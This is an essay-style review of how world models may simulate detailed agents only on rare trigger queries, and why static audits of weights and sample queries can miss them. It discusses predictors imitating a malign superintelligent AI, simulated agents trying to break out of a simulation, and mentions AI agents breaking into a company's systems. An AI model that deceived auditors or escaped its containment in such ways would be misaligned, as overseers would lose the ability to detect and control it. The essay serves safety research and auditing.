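# World Models That Simulate Agents Only When Asked, and the Limits of Auditing Them

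## Background: how a world model represents people, and what an audit looks at

A world model is a learned system that answers queries by predicting facts or events. Some queries are about rainfall or the strength of an alloy, but many are about people, directly or indirectly. The price of copper next spring, for example, depends on what miners, traders and ministers decide to do. A broadly useful world model therefore has to predict agents. An agent is anything whose behaviour an observer predicts well by treating it as choosing actions to reach goals, given its beliefs. People, firms and chess programs are all agents in this sense. Some queries require the model to follow an agent's reasoning much more closely than others do, so the claim "this model contains no detailed agents" is harder to check than it looks.

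The term "world model" also has a narrower use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, reserve it for something inside a network. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network takes in pictures from a camera and drives the motors, and somewhere in between it holds a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it. They call the floor plan the world model, whereas the wider sense covers the whole predictor. The wider sense suits a discussion of auditing because a developer hands over the whole predictor.

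### From query to answer

Most world models of interest are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same for every query. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes while answering a query. They don't exist until the query arrives, and each query produces different ones. Someone with a copy of the weights has the complete program, in a sense, but has not seen the activations it produces when it runs.

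A network's activations can carry information about people. Li and colleagues discuss a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of one of its neurons, a single number, tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed, though nobody had trained the network to detect this. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple function (usually linear) that they train to predict some property from the activations. To check whether the network uses the property, they change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. A network's predictive accuracy alone doesn't show whether it represents or uses such properties. A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of moves, and it would be odd to say that program has a model of the game.

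A query is everything the model receives for one answer, both the question and its context. The context can supply much of what defines a simulated person. *Memphis* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent in which a general-purpose language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, served as the world model and simulated everything around the agent, including workers, shops, a client, traffic and the passage of time. Each call began a new session with no memory of the last. Everything particular to those people came from a folder containing 65 lines of instructions, a list of facts, the model's own notes, and chats with workers that showed how they had behaved. An inspection of the same weights a month earlier could therefore hardly have revealed this client.

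The amount of calculation can also differ between queries. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that takes a query (x, y) and outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that statement y is true in context x. The predictor can produce this estimate directly, or a component called the Explainer can generate several further statements that bear on y, which the predictor evaluates and averages over. If y is about a person, one of these statements may well be about her beliefs, which the direct calculation might not have involved.

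### Coarse and detailed models of people

Suppose a world model is asked how many cars will turn left at a certain junction between eight and nine tomorrow. If 600 cars usually come through in that hour and three drivers in ten turn left, the forecast is 180. If the drivers choose independently, the standard deviation is √(600 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 11 cars. The model can make this forecast without representing any driver's reasons for turning left or going straight on, and working through the reasons of all 600 would take far more computation than an improvement of a few cars would justify.

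A coarse agent model is a summary that predicts what an agent does without working through the agent's reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to explain why a predictor with limited computing power relies on summaries. Quantum physics applies to every molecule in principle, but the equations take too much computation to solve for large ones, so chemists use approximations that hold within a domain, and biologists use even coarser ones. The paper's point is about theories in general, but it extends fairly easily to theories of people.

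A different query might ask whether a named negotiator who is selling a small firm will accept the full asking price, paid over ten years out of the firm's own profits. She has never had an offer of this kind. She has accepted three in ten first offers, so the coarse answer is 0.3. But that figure comes from ordinary offers, and because the query is about one person, the errors can't cancel out as they would across a crowd.

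A better answer has to consider the choice from her point of view. Suppose accepting is worth 10 points to her, and holding out for cash is worth 14 if the buyer is desperate and 4 if he is not. If she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he is desperate, holding out is worth 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 4 = 11, and she refuses. If she thinks the chance is 0.5, holding out is worth 9, and she accepts. The prediction depends on how likely she thinks it is that the buyer is desperate, which a tally of her past deals does not include.

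A detailed agent model is a computation that works through an agent's beliefs, goals and choice among plans step by step. A world model instantiates one when it runs that computation while answering a particular query. Testers will need more precise criteria before they can look for a detailed agent model, but the junction and the negotiator are different enough to show the contrast.

A model of a person can draw on a lot of information about her without being detailed in this sense. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) discusses "digital twins", language models that answer as a specific person based on that person's earlier responses. In a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, twins built from interviews and surveys were given survey questions they had not seen, and they matched people's answers 86% as consistently as those people repeated their own answers. A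 model could predict individuals this well after learning only that people who answer one question a certain way tend to answer another a certain way.

In other cases, the model captures very little of the individual. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models a person's social-media posts and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed near the middle of the scale, and more text did not reliably improve them. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are several generations old, so the result illustrates coarse prediction but doesn't show the limits of current systems.

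*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the negotiator. It had language models bargain in 160 pairs over five issues. Each side had a private table of points, so the researchers knew what each side wanted. The pairs reached agreement 96.2% of the time, and the transcripts read like competent bargaining. Yet on the one issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, 76.6% of the deals missed it. When asked for their partner's top priority, the models named it correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

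The models' answers also depended partly on their own interests. Given the same transcript, a model identified the partner's priority 66.6% of the time when its own table matched the partner's, and 51.6% when the researchers had inverted the table. The models were therefore inferring something about the partner, but less than their fluent talk suggests, and Li and colleagues stress that no one could tell this from the transcripts alone. Terse output presumably calls for the same caution, since a bare "0.3" could come from a table of averages or from a long simulation of the negotiator's reasoning.

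Looking inside the network can help an audit. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences that two toy agents produced by reacting to each other. Each agent was an automaton with a hidden memory state. For each agent separately, a linear probe on the network's activations recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the agent's hidden states, with a near-perfect fit (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers overwrote the part of the activations that represented one agent, the network's output moved about 98% of the way to the prediction that the new values implied, though this kind of editing was less effective for some other processes.

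Tracking the agents separately takes fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. For example, if each agent has three hidden states and the action passed between them has three values, separate tracking takes 10 dimensions instead of 26. These automata had no goals and made no plans, so the experiment did not produce a detailed agent model. But it does show that training on interaction alone can give a network a separate working part for each agent.

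### Predicting an agent and being one

Suppose the model predicts that the negotiator will bluff about a rival bid. It may have worked out why the bluff would benefit the negotiator, but it has not bluffed anyone. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what agents do from choosing predictions for their effects. A predictor that gave a false probability of 0.3 because the buyer would then raise his offer would be an agent in the deal, even if its only output was that number.

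An agent prefers some outcomes to others. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a chess engine, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier whose training rewards only a high probability on the correct label. According to the paper, a network that learns to match the distribution of human text also has no goals as a predictor of that text. The paper adds that sampling text from such a network in a context that sets up a goal often produces goal-directed behaviour, because humans are agents and the network imitates them. The buyer's software is only forecasting when it predicts the negotiator's next email, but if her own firm's software makes the same prediction and sends the email, it is acting in the negotiation.

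Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, draw a related distinction between a language model and the characters in the text it produces. They give the example of a model continuing a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. They write that continuing the story requires modelling what both characters believe, intend and desire. "Requires" may be too strong, since the plot is familiar and a network could perhaps complete it from its similarity to many others.

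That doubt doesn't undermine their main point, which is that it is sensible to talk about David's goals and much riskier to talk about the network's. They describe one view in which the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own, and an opposite view in which it has aims and merely plays the characters. They are unsure how well either view fits today's AI assistants.

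Philosophers also disagree about what such a character is. *Fictionalism about Personas* sets out three positions: the network really has the character's mental states, it simulates the character, or it just generates fiction. An auditor probably doesn't need to settle this dispute. The auditor is asking whether some computation worked through David's options, and the answer should be the same under all three positions.

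So a model that is not itself an agent could still contain detailed agents. For example, a predictor with no goals could instantiate one every time somebody asked about the negotiator.

### Why anyone would want to make the claim

Even if predicting an agent is not the same as being one, it matters whether a predictor works through an agent's reasoning when that agent is a good strategist and its reasoning feeds the answer. The blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing the essay *Simulators* (2022) by the writer Janus, gives the example of a user who asks a language model for the best way to obtain paperclips. To answer literally, the model would have to work out what an agent that cared only about paperclips would do. That agent might recommend running a certain piece of code, and the code might turn the system into just such an agent. The post tells this with some irony, and the user has to be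 foolish enough to run the code, but the model still simulates a strategist that the user did not ask for.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a predictor asked to continue an article from the future may assign a high probability to a malign superintelligent AI having written it, and then produce what such an AI would write. This could happen even if the training data contains no such AI. The paper considers attempting this imitation dangerous even if the predictor is far from superintelligent. How dangerous it is must depend on how well the predictor can imitate such an AI, since a weak imitation may scheme poorly. So far, there is no known demonstration of a simulated strategist steering the answers of a world model in actual use.

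The question matters in practice because of "Scientist AI", which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a safer path than building AI agents. A Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals, and the research organisation LawZero is now building one. The argument for its safety depends heavily on its having no goals, so any goal-directed computation that appeared inside the predictor on certain queries would need a separate explanation. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified "implicit agency", and attributes part of it to training on text written by people who had goals.

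The proposed predictor may still contain detailed models of agents. The 2025 paper describes a system meant to understand deceptive agents well enough to predict them. To guard against misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues do suggest barring users of a public version from asking about the behaviour of agents. This would also block many of the queries for which a detailed agent model is worth the resources it uses.

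Some people also worry that a simulated mind might have moral standing. Marks and colleagues consider moral standing plausible but highly uncertain for AI systems in general.

### What an auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the auditing of the most advanced AI systems as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, and verification of its safety claims, using non-public information. An auditor might have to verify the claim "This model contains no detailed agents." In a static audit, which ends before the model is put into use, the auditor studies the weights and the model's behaviour on a fixed set of queries, then reports.

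Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from more access, data and compute. Access ranges from the model's output alone, through the probabilities it assigns to words, to the activations of more and more layers. Data is the number of queries the auditor can put to the model, and compute is the size of the auditor's probe. They tested lie detection on four large language models, with between 100 and 3,000 queries per model. Most of the improvement came from seeing one layer of activations. However, more access did not always help when the lies were of a type missing from the auditor's training examples, so it may not help an auditor find a kind of computation that no one has yet catalogued.

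Developers already do some of this work themselves. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic uses activation probes for traits such as deception in its pre-release audits. Outsiders can have much less access. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three external researchers had six days to examine seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

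However much access an auditor has, activations exist only for queries that somebody runs. An auditor who runs 3,000 queries about junctions, rainfall and routine sales may find coarse agent models every time, and may report that truthfully. The weights, though open to inspection throughout, hold at most the ability to work through a negotiator's reasoning. The model represents a particular negotiator, with her beliefs and the unusual offer in front of her, only when a query calls for it. Some months after the audit, a buyer might type in her name and ask whether she will sign. A claim that the model represents people only coarsely is reassuring only if it also covers the computations the weights will carry out on queries like this one, which nobody had written when the audit was done.

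## How a query can produce a detailed agent

When the buyer asks whether the negotiator will sign, the world model could give the coarse answer of 0.3 with very little computation. Working through the negotiator's goals and beliefs would probably produce a better forecast, but it would take more computation. A model that does this for the negotiator, but uses averages for the drivers at the junction, shows refinement on demand. It replaces a coarse agent model with a detailed one only when a query makes the extra accuracy worth the extra computation. A query that causes this replacement is called a trigger query.

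### When detail is worth its cost

The rule fits in one line. The model refines if

E[L_coarse − L_detailed] > λ × ΔC

The left side is the expected reduction in loss, where loss is a penalty for bad forecasts. On the right, ΔC is the extra computation and λ is the penalty for each unit of it, in the same units as the loss.

A common penalty is log loss, which equals −ln p if the forecast gave probability p to what happened. If 0.3 is right on average for negotiators like this one, the coarse forecast has an expected loss of −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7, or about 0.61. Suppose a detailed model would forecast 0.9 a quarter of the time and 0.1 otherwise, which still averages 0.3. Its expected loss is about 0.33 in either case, so the detail reduces expected loss by roughly 0.29. If each extra unit of computation adds a penalty of 0.01, the model should refine when the detail takes 20 extra units,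 for a penalty of 0.20, but not when it takes 40, for a penalty of 0.40.

Applying the same method to all 600 drivers at the junction reduces the standard deviation of the forecast from about 11 cars to about 7, which improves the expected log loss by about 0.42. At the same penalty of 0.20 per person, the total penalty is 120, which far exceeds that improvement. The method is therefore worth using for the negotiator but not for the drivers.

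*Conditioning Predictive Models* reached a similar conclusion without the formula. Simulating more of the world brings diminishing returns in accuracy, so the paper argues that a language model will probably simulate the surroundings of whoever is writing the predicted text in more detail than remote parts of the world. If so, the people most likely to be simulated in detail are the writer and those the writer is dealing with.

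A trained network can follow the rule without estimating the gain from a detailed computation or what other computation it would displace. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the network has limited room for computation. In a network with a fixed number of layers, every word gets the same amount of computation, so working through the negotiator's beliefs takes up room those layers could have used for something else. The network will score better if it works through her beliefs only when the answer depends on them. Training could therefore tie the detailed computation to cues that accompanied large gains in the training data, such as a proper name next to an unusual offer.

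However, cues can be wrong, so a network might run the detailed computation where it doesn't help or skip it where it would. An auditor therefore can't list the queries that trigger this computation just by working out where detail would be useful.

### A system with the rule written in

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that applies such a rule explicitly to answer questions about what people in short stories and videos believe or want. The program starts with as few mental variables as it can and gives each candidate model a score, U = R − C. R is the negative of the entropy of the answer, so it rises as the answer becomes more certain, and C is 0.02 for each hidden mental variable. The program accepts an answer if the score is at least −0.693, which is the value of R when two answers are equally likely.

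In one example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey nibbles them behind her back, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The query is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The initial model includes only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.50 because it can't determine whether she saw the damage. Its score of −0.733 is too low, so the program adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97. The uncertainty falls by 0.558, for an added penalty of 0.02.

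Across five benchmarks, the program answered 80.9% of questions correctly and used about 11,300 tokens (word fragments) per question. A variant that always used a full model of an agent with goals and incomplete information answered 72.0% correctly and used 15,000 tokens. The full model was more accurate on one benchmark that suited it, at 79.8% to the program's 75.5%. The overall results give some reason to expect that a well-trained predictor would also be selective about when it models agents in detail.

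AutoToM departs from the formula in two ways that matter for auditing. It rewards confidence instead of accuracy, so it can stop at a confident but wrong answer. It also runs each enlarged model before keeping or discarding it. On some queries, it therefore runs a more detailed model than the one that produces the final answer, and an auditor who looked only at the final model would miss that computation.

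People may do something comparable. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) compared models of how people plan routes through a grid and predict the motion of objects. A model that adds detail to the scene as the simulation proceeds was better than rival models at predicting what people later remembered. The added details were features of the scene, however, not anyone's beliefs or goals.

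### What an audit of 10,000 queries would miss

Take an invented world model, the example predictor, which answers 10 million queries a day. One query in 100,000 is a trigger query. An auditor draws 10,000 queries at random from the same mix and checks each one perfectly. The chance that the sample contains no trigger query is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

So about nine in ten such audits find no detailed agent. Once the developer deploys the predictor, it instantiates about 100 detailed agents a day. All 100 may be harmless simulations of people haggling over small firms. The rate measures how often the claim "this model contains no detailed agents" fails, not how much harm follows.

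These figures assume a random sample of future queries, which auditors rarely have. If the test set contains only queries about junctions, rainfall and routine sales, the chance of a miss is close to 100%. Trigger queries may also arrive in clumps. All 100 a day could come from one company whose bargaining software started calling the predictor a month after the audit, so no sample of earlier traffic would have contained them. A clean sample still puts an upper limit on the rate of trigger queries in the traffic it came from, but the limit is loose at this sample size.

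*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a similar calculation for a user who runs a predictor many times in parallel. If each run independently has a probability p of simulating a deceptive AI, the user should expect to encounter one after about 1/p runs, which is 100,000 runs at the example predictor's rate. The paper adds that the runs may not be independent. A capable predictor may already assign a probability near 0 or 1 to such AIs being present in the scenario. In that case, almost all similar runs contain one or almost none do, so repeating the query changes the risk very little.

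### Uneven effort in existing systems

As far as is known, no one has demonstrated the whole sequence, from coarse forecast to detailed agent, in a deployed world model. But researchers have built systems that use different amounts of computation for different queries.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, presents a language world model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent's actions. If the agent types a command, for example, the model predicts what the terminal will print. It writes out a chain of reasoning before each prediction. The researchers took 129 of these chains from selected demonstrations in four kinds of environment and counted how often the model broke off with "Wait!" to re-examine something. They found 1,347 cases, or 10.4 per prediction. The average was 16.9 for terminal commands and 12.7 for calls to external tools, which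 implies an average of about six for web search and software engineering combined, although one software engineering prediction had 56.

These are counts of self-corrections, and a chain with many of them isn't necessarily long. They show that the model has more to reconsider on some queries than on others. But the average is highest for the terminal, where there is usually no person to predict. In one example, the model had to give the size of a file it had seen several turns earlier, and it counted the characters one by one to get 53.

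The search environment is a better example of tracking an agent. The model has the answer the agent is looking for, and it must write plausible search results without revealing that answer when the agent has asked about something else. To do this, it separates what the agent knows from what the environment should reveal. The model made fewer self-corrections per prediction in search than in the terminal. But tracking what an agent knows is only part of a detailed agent model, which would also work through the agent's goals and its choice among plans.

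Other networks vary how much they compute before they produce any output. An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A looped language model passes the token through the same block of layers several times, so L layers used U times give the depth of L × U layers (*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, 2026). Some of these models also have a learned gate that gives a probability of stopping after each loop, and the model stops looping once the running total of those probabilities crosses a threshold.

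*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced one such family, called Ouro. Its gate learned to distinguish easy inputs from hard ones during general training, although that training did not directly tie stopping to whether another loop would help. Specialised training for the gate raised accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 loops. In this small-scale case, a network came to follow something like the refinement rule without anyone writing the rule down, and followed it a little better after targeted training.

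Later work found the same pattern. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), stopping early on easy tokens and late on hard ones gave higher accuracy than a fixed number of loops at every average depth. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) graded tasks by the number of operations they required, and its gates sent harder examples to later loops. The early loops of networks with gates were often less accurate than those of networks trained with a fixed stopping pattern, and much of the improvement came in later loops. An auditor who examined only the first loops could miss most of the useful computation.

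Some looped models cannot vary their depth. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, the performance of Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which has no gate, fell to zero when it was made to stop after one loop instead of two.

This variation in computing time isn't evidence of a detailed agent. *VDAWorld* (2025) builds small simulation programs from images, and its simulations of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, ran about 100 times faster than those of complex heat flow, though neither contains an agent with a goal. A small amount of computation doesn't rule out a detailed agent either. Once the negotiator's beliefs and payoffs were in place, working out her choice took a few multiplications, which a network could do within its ordinary layers. A record of computing time might help an auditor choose which queries to look at, but it can't show what the model computed.

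### Which queries are likely triggers

The refinement rule suggests looking for detailed agents in places such as unfamiliar strategic situations, although nobody has tested its predictions on a deployed world model. A network that has seen thousands of similar deals can learn what people usually do in them, but it has little to copy when an offer is unlike any made before.

Detail helps even more when beliefs are nested. On one of the benchmarks in AutoToM, GPT-4o alone correctly answered 65% of questions about where a character thinks an object is, and the explicit method answered 75%. On questions about what one character thinks another thinks, GPT-4o scored 40% and the explicit method scored 70%, so the explicit method's lead grew from 10 points to 30. That growth matters more than the exact figures, because the benchmark had only 200 questions and GPT-4o is several generations old.

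Queries about one named person are also likely to trigger a detailed simulation, because errors cannot cancel out as they could across a crowd. But if the model has no information about the person, a detailed simulation would mostly elaborate on guesses, and a coarse answer may be as good. A negotiator whose emails are in the context, or a head of state with decades of speeches in the training data, is a better candidate.

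The length of the conversation also matters. Suppose a coarse model predicts each turn correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It gets all 50 turns of a conversation right about 8% of the time. With a probability of 0.99 per turn, this rises to about 61%. Once a model has inferred the negotiator's goals, it can also use them to predict every later turn, so the computation needed to infer them is spread over many turns.

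In a long interaction, a predictor can end up supplying an agent's actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. Someone asks the model to predict what a capable agent would do, carries out that action, and asks for the next one. The resulting agent is often less competent than the original. In the paper's example, an expert trader uses private information to decide whether to buy or sell and always makes a profit. A model trained on the trades without that information learns that every trade is profitable. When it has to produce the trades itself, it buys or sells at random, treats its own purchase as evidence that the price is about to rise, and loses money half the time.

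Another of their examples shows why we shouldn't infer detailed reasoning from purposeful behaviour. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If players choose at random, two-thirds of the winners will have started with a heart, so a predictor asked for a winner's first move favours the heart. A diamond is the better start for a player who will choose diamonds in the remaining rounds. The predictor appears to be pursuing the prize cautiously, but it could produce this behaviour from a tally of past games, without working through any player's reasoning.

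Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the trader's kind of error and moves the policy towards the best one. They point out that much of the training that turns language models into assistants works this way. An audit that found only clumsy simulated agents before such training would therefore be weak evidence about the model afterwards.

Finally, some queries describe a text that an AI probably wrote. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 such a game was most likely played by two exceptional people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. The same inference applies to other work as AI improves. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people solving a hard research problem within a month, and 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a hidden AI that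 would certainly publish a solution. If the query describes a published solution, the AI is ten times as likely as people to be the author, and the predictor should write mostly as that AI would.

The paper also reports that GPT-3.5, an early model, ended an article it was asked to write on the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. The paper acknowledges that the model's extra training to follow instructions may have biased it towards naming an AI. Predicting an AI author also doesn't always require a detailed agent model, since a predictor can continue a bland article in an AI's style from surface habits alone. A detailed model is more likely to be needed when the content depends on what the AI is trying to achieve, which is also when a simulated strategist would be most worrying.

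### Could a good model avoid the detail?

A better world model might need detailed agents less often, perhaps never. In *Research Agenda* (2025), alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes building a powerful world model that has no agent attached and that people could read much as they read a large computer program. Part of the agenda's definition of "safe" is that the model must not produce superintelligent simulated agents.

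The agenda suggests predicting one part of the world by modelling the overall situation first and then adding detail only for that part. This makes refinement on demand a design principle. The agenda's example starts with the state of the economy, narrows to one corporation, and ends with a single person, predicting how a political event affected an acquaintance who holds a particular job there.

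A commenter objected that agents are involved in nearly everything we observe, except perhaps basic physics, so a model that left them out would be extremely unreliable. A model that included them would have to represent agents that might suspect they are in a simulation and act on that suspicion. Ruthenis replied that a model of biology or physics might not need agents at all, and that elsewhere a good model can use abstractions to predict the outcome directly. We can use the sine function, for example, without adding up the infinite series x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − … that it summarises. Similarly, a model could predict where a chain of people anticipating one another will settle without simulating every link.

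Predicting the traces that agents leave doesn't necessarily take detailed models of those agents, though the commenter is right that the traces are almost everywhere. The copper price depends on thousands of traders, but a forecaster can often predict it well from supply, demand and stocks. Ruthenis's reply covers many such cases, but its claim is limited to a large class of situations, and an auditor has to worry about the rest.

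The negotiator example shows where the two positions differ. Given her payoffs, she accepts whenever she thinks the chance that the buyer is desperate is below 0.6. A model that stored this threshold could predict her choice without comparing her options again. Training would probably find such a shortcut for an offer that comes up every day. When the terms are new, the model has to work out a new threshold from her goals and beliefs, and that computation is very close to the detailed agent model that the shortcut was meant to replace. Better abstractions should therefore make trigger queries rarer, but there is no good reason yet to expect them to disappear.

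Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, cares less about whether a predictor searches or plans internally than about why it does so. Some processing happens only because it helps produce the prediction, and would happen in the same way and for the same reasons if the computer were in a bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Other processing happens because of its expected effects on the outside world. Byrnes argues that a predictor trained to guess existing data, such as the hidden next word of an old text, gains nothing from trying to influence the world, because the answer is fixed before the guess. A critic replied that the simplest network that predicts well might have aims in the outside world even if training never rewarded them. Byrnes doubted this, though without much confidence, because a network unable to plan in the real world should be simpler still.

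If Byrnes is right, a predictor can work through the negotiator's plans without having any plans of its own for the buyer. The argument is weaker for the agent inside the prediction. Byrnes accepts that a predictor could faithfully simulate a person who suspects that the world is a simulation and tries to break out, and that the attempt might affect the computer running the simulation. Byrnes is mildly optimistic that a larger, well-aligned system built around the predictor could learn to avoid emulating possibly hostile minds step by step, or to do so only in a secure enclosure. In the refinement rule, this would add a large penalty for detail about adversaries. The larger system would have to apply the penalty using only the coarse model, before the detailed one had run.

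## Defining the claim before testing it

Auditors and systems that penalise detailed simulations of adversaries both need a rule for recognising such simulations. For the query about the negotiator, the rule has to distinguish between answering from her stored average of 0.3, from a stored threshold of 0.6 for the chance that the buyer is desperate, and from a full calculation using her payoffs and beliefs. Only the full calculation is a detailed agent model, but on the usual terms the threshold gives the same answers.

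### Four kinds of criterion

One kind of criterion looks only at behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting something from its beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". For a falling stone, predicting from physical laws and its physical make-up works better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple a description as "it wants the room at 20 degrees".

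*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation by comparing two sets of descriptions of a system. Device descriptions map inputs straight to outputs, while agent descriptions name a goal and assume the system mostly acts to reach it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent. In one test, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles or just turned at walls, a device was far more likely.

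This criterion doesn't help much with the negotiator. She is an agent, so any accurate forecast of her choices will look like an agent's choices, whether the forecast comes from the threshold or the full calculation. Orseau and colleagues give a similar example from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network can play at a high level without searching ahead, yet the simplest description of the network is that it wants to win.

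Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, add that a single two-way choice already has such a short description that naming a goal can't shorten it. Whether she will sign is such a choice. They instead propose a causal test, which counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse could learn this, it would change direction. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly fails the test because it would not adapt if somebody widened the pipe.

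To apply the test to the negotiator, suppose the query lowers the value of holding out against a desperate buyer from 14 points to 11. If she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the buyer is desperate, holding out is worth 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.9. Accepting is still worth 10, so she should now accept. The full calculation predicts this, but the stored threshold still predicts a refusal.

A bigger table with a threshold for every set of terms the auditor tries would also pass. The result also depends on what counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By their definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. The same is true of a trained policy with frozen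 weights. A world model in use usually has frozen weights too, so an auditor should put the new terms in the query and check whether the simulated negotiator adapts.

An auditor could also vary the stated chance until the prediction flips. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that relies on such switch points. If an agent with a known utility performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of that environment. Levine stresses that the theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents this model internally. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) similarly point out in *AI in a vat* that world models with different internal mechanisms can produce exactly the same relation between actions and outcomes.

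Some criteria concern internal structure, meaning separate parts for beliefs, goals and a search over plans. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, while it found its way to a goal square on a grid. A nonlinear probe of its activations identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the grid the probe recovered, so the model's inaccurate map may explain many of its mistakes. Another probe predicted the next move 66% of the time, but all of the next five moves only 7% of the time. However, overwriting activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves. The network seems to hold a rough map and a short plan, but the experiment doesn't establish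 that these produce its choices.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any criterion for goal-directedness can be objective, partly because the same goal can take many forms inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and probes of the raw weights failed to identify which task a network had learned. An auditor who can read activations on chosen queries has an easier job. Their other objection is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for cheese might want any cheese, this cheese, or just something to eat. But an auditor doesn't have to settle what the negotiator ultimately wants, and only needs a definition that different auditors would apply in the same way.

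The resources a model uses are a weak criterion on their own, since the full calculation for the negotiator takes only a few multiplications. They do matter in theory. Orseau and colleagues observe that if computing time is not counted, a "device" can be a program that runs the agent, and the distinction between devices and agents nearly disappears.

| Criterion | Stored average (0.3) | Stored threshold (0.6) | Full calculation |
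|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |
| Causal test | Not an agent | Fails when payoffs change | Agent |
| Internal structure | No beliefs or goals | A belief, but no goals or comparison | Beliefs, goals and a comparison |
| Resources used | Almost none | Almost none | A few multiplications |

### A definition in full, and where it goes wrong

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a precise behavioural measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It applies to a policy π, which gives the probability of each decision D in light of the information available, Pa_D. Choose a utility function U. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it, and call the set of these policies Π_U. Then

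MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

where n_D is the number of options at decision D. The formula measures how much better the best goal-based prediction does than a uniform guess.

Suppose accepting an offer is worth 10 points to a simulated negotiator. She is equally likely to put the chance that the buyer is desperate at 0.7 or at 0.5, which makes holding out worth 11 or 9 points. She picks the better option 80% of the time. For a single decision, the policies in Π_U give each option a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. The values differ by one point, so the better option has probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which is 0.8 when β = ln 4. The expected log score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, against −0.69 for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19. If she always picks the better option,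 MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one two-way decision. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures for a mouse that heads for its cheese 80% of the time and for one that always does.

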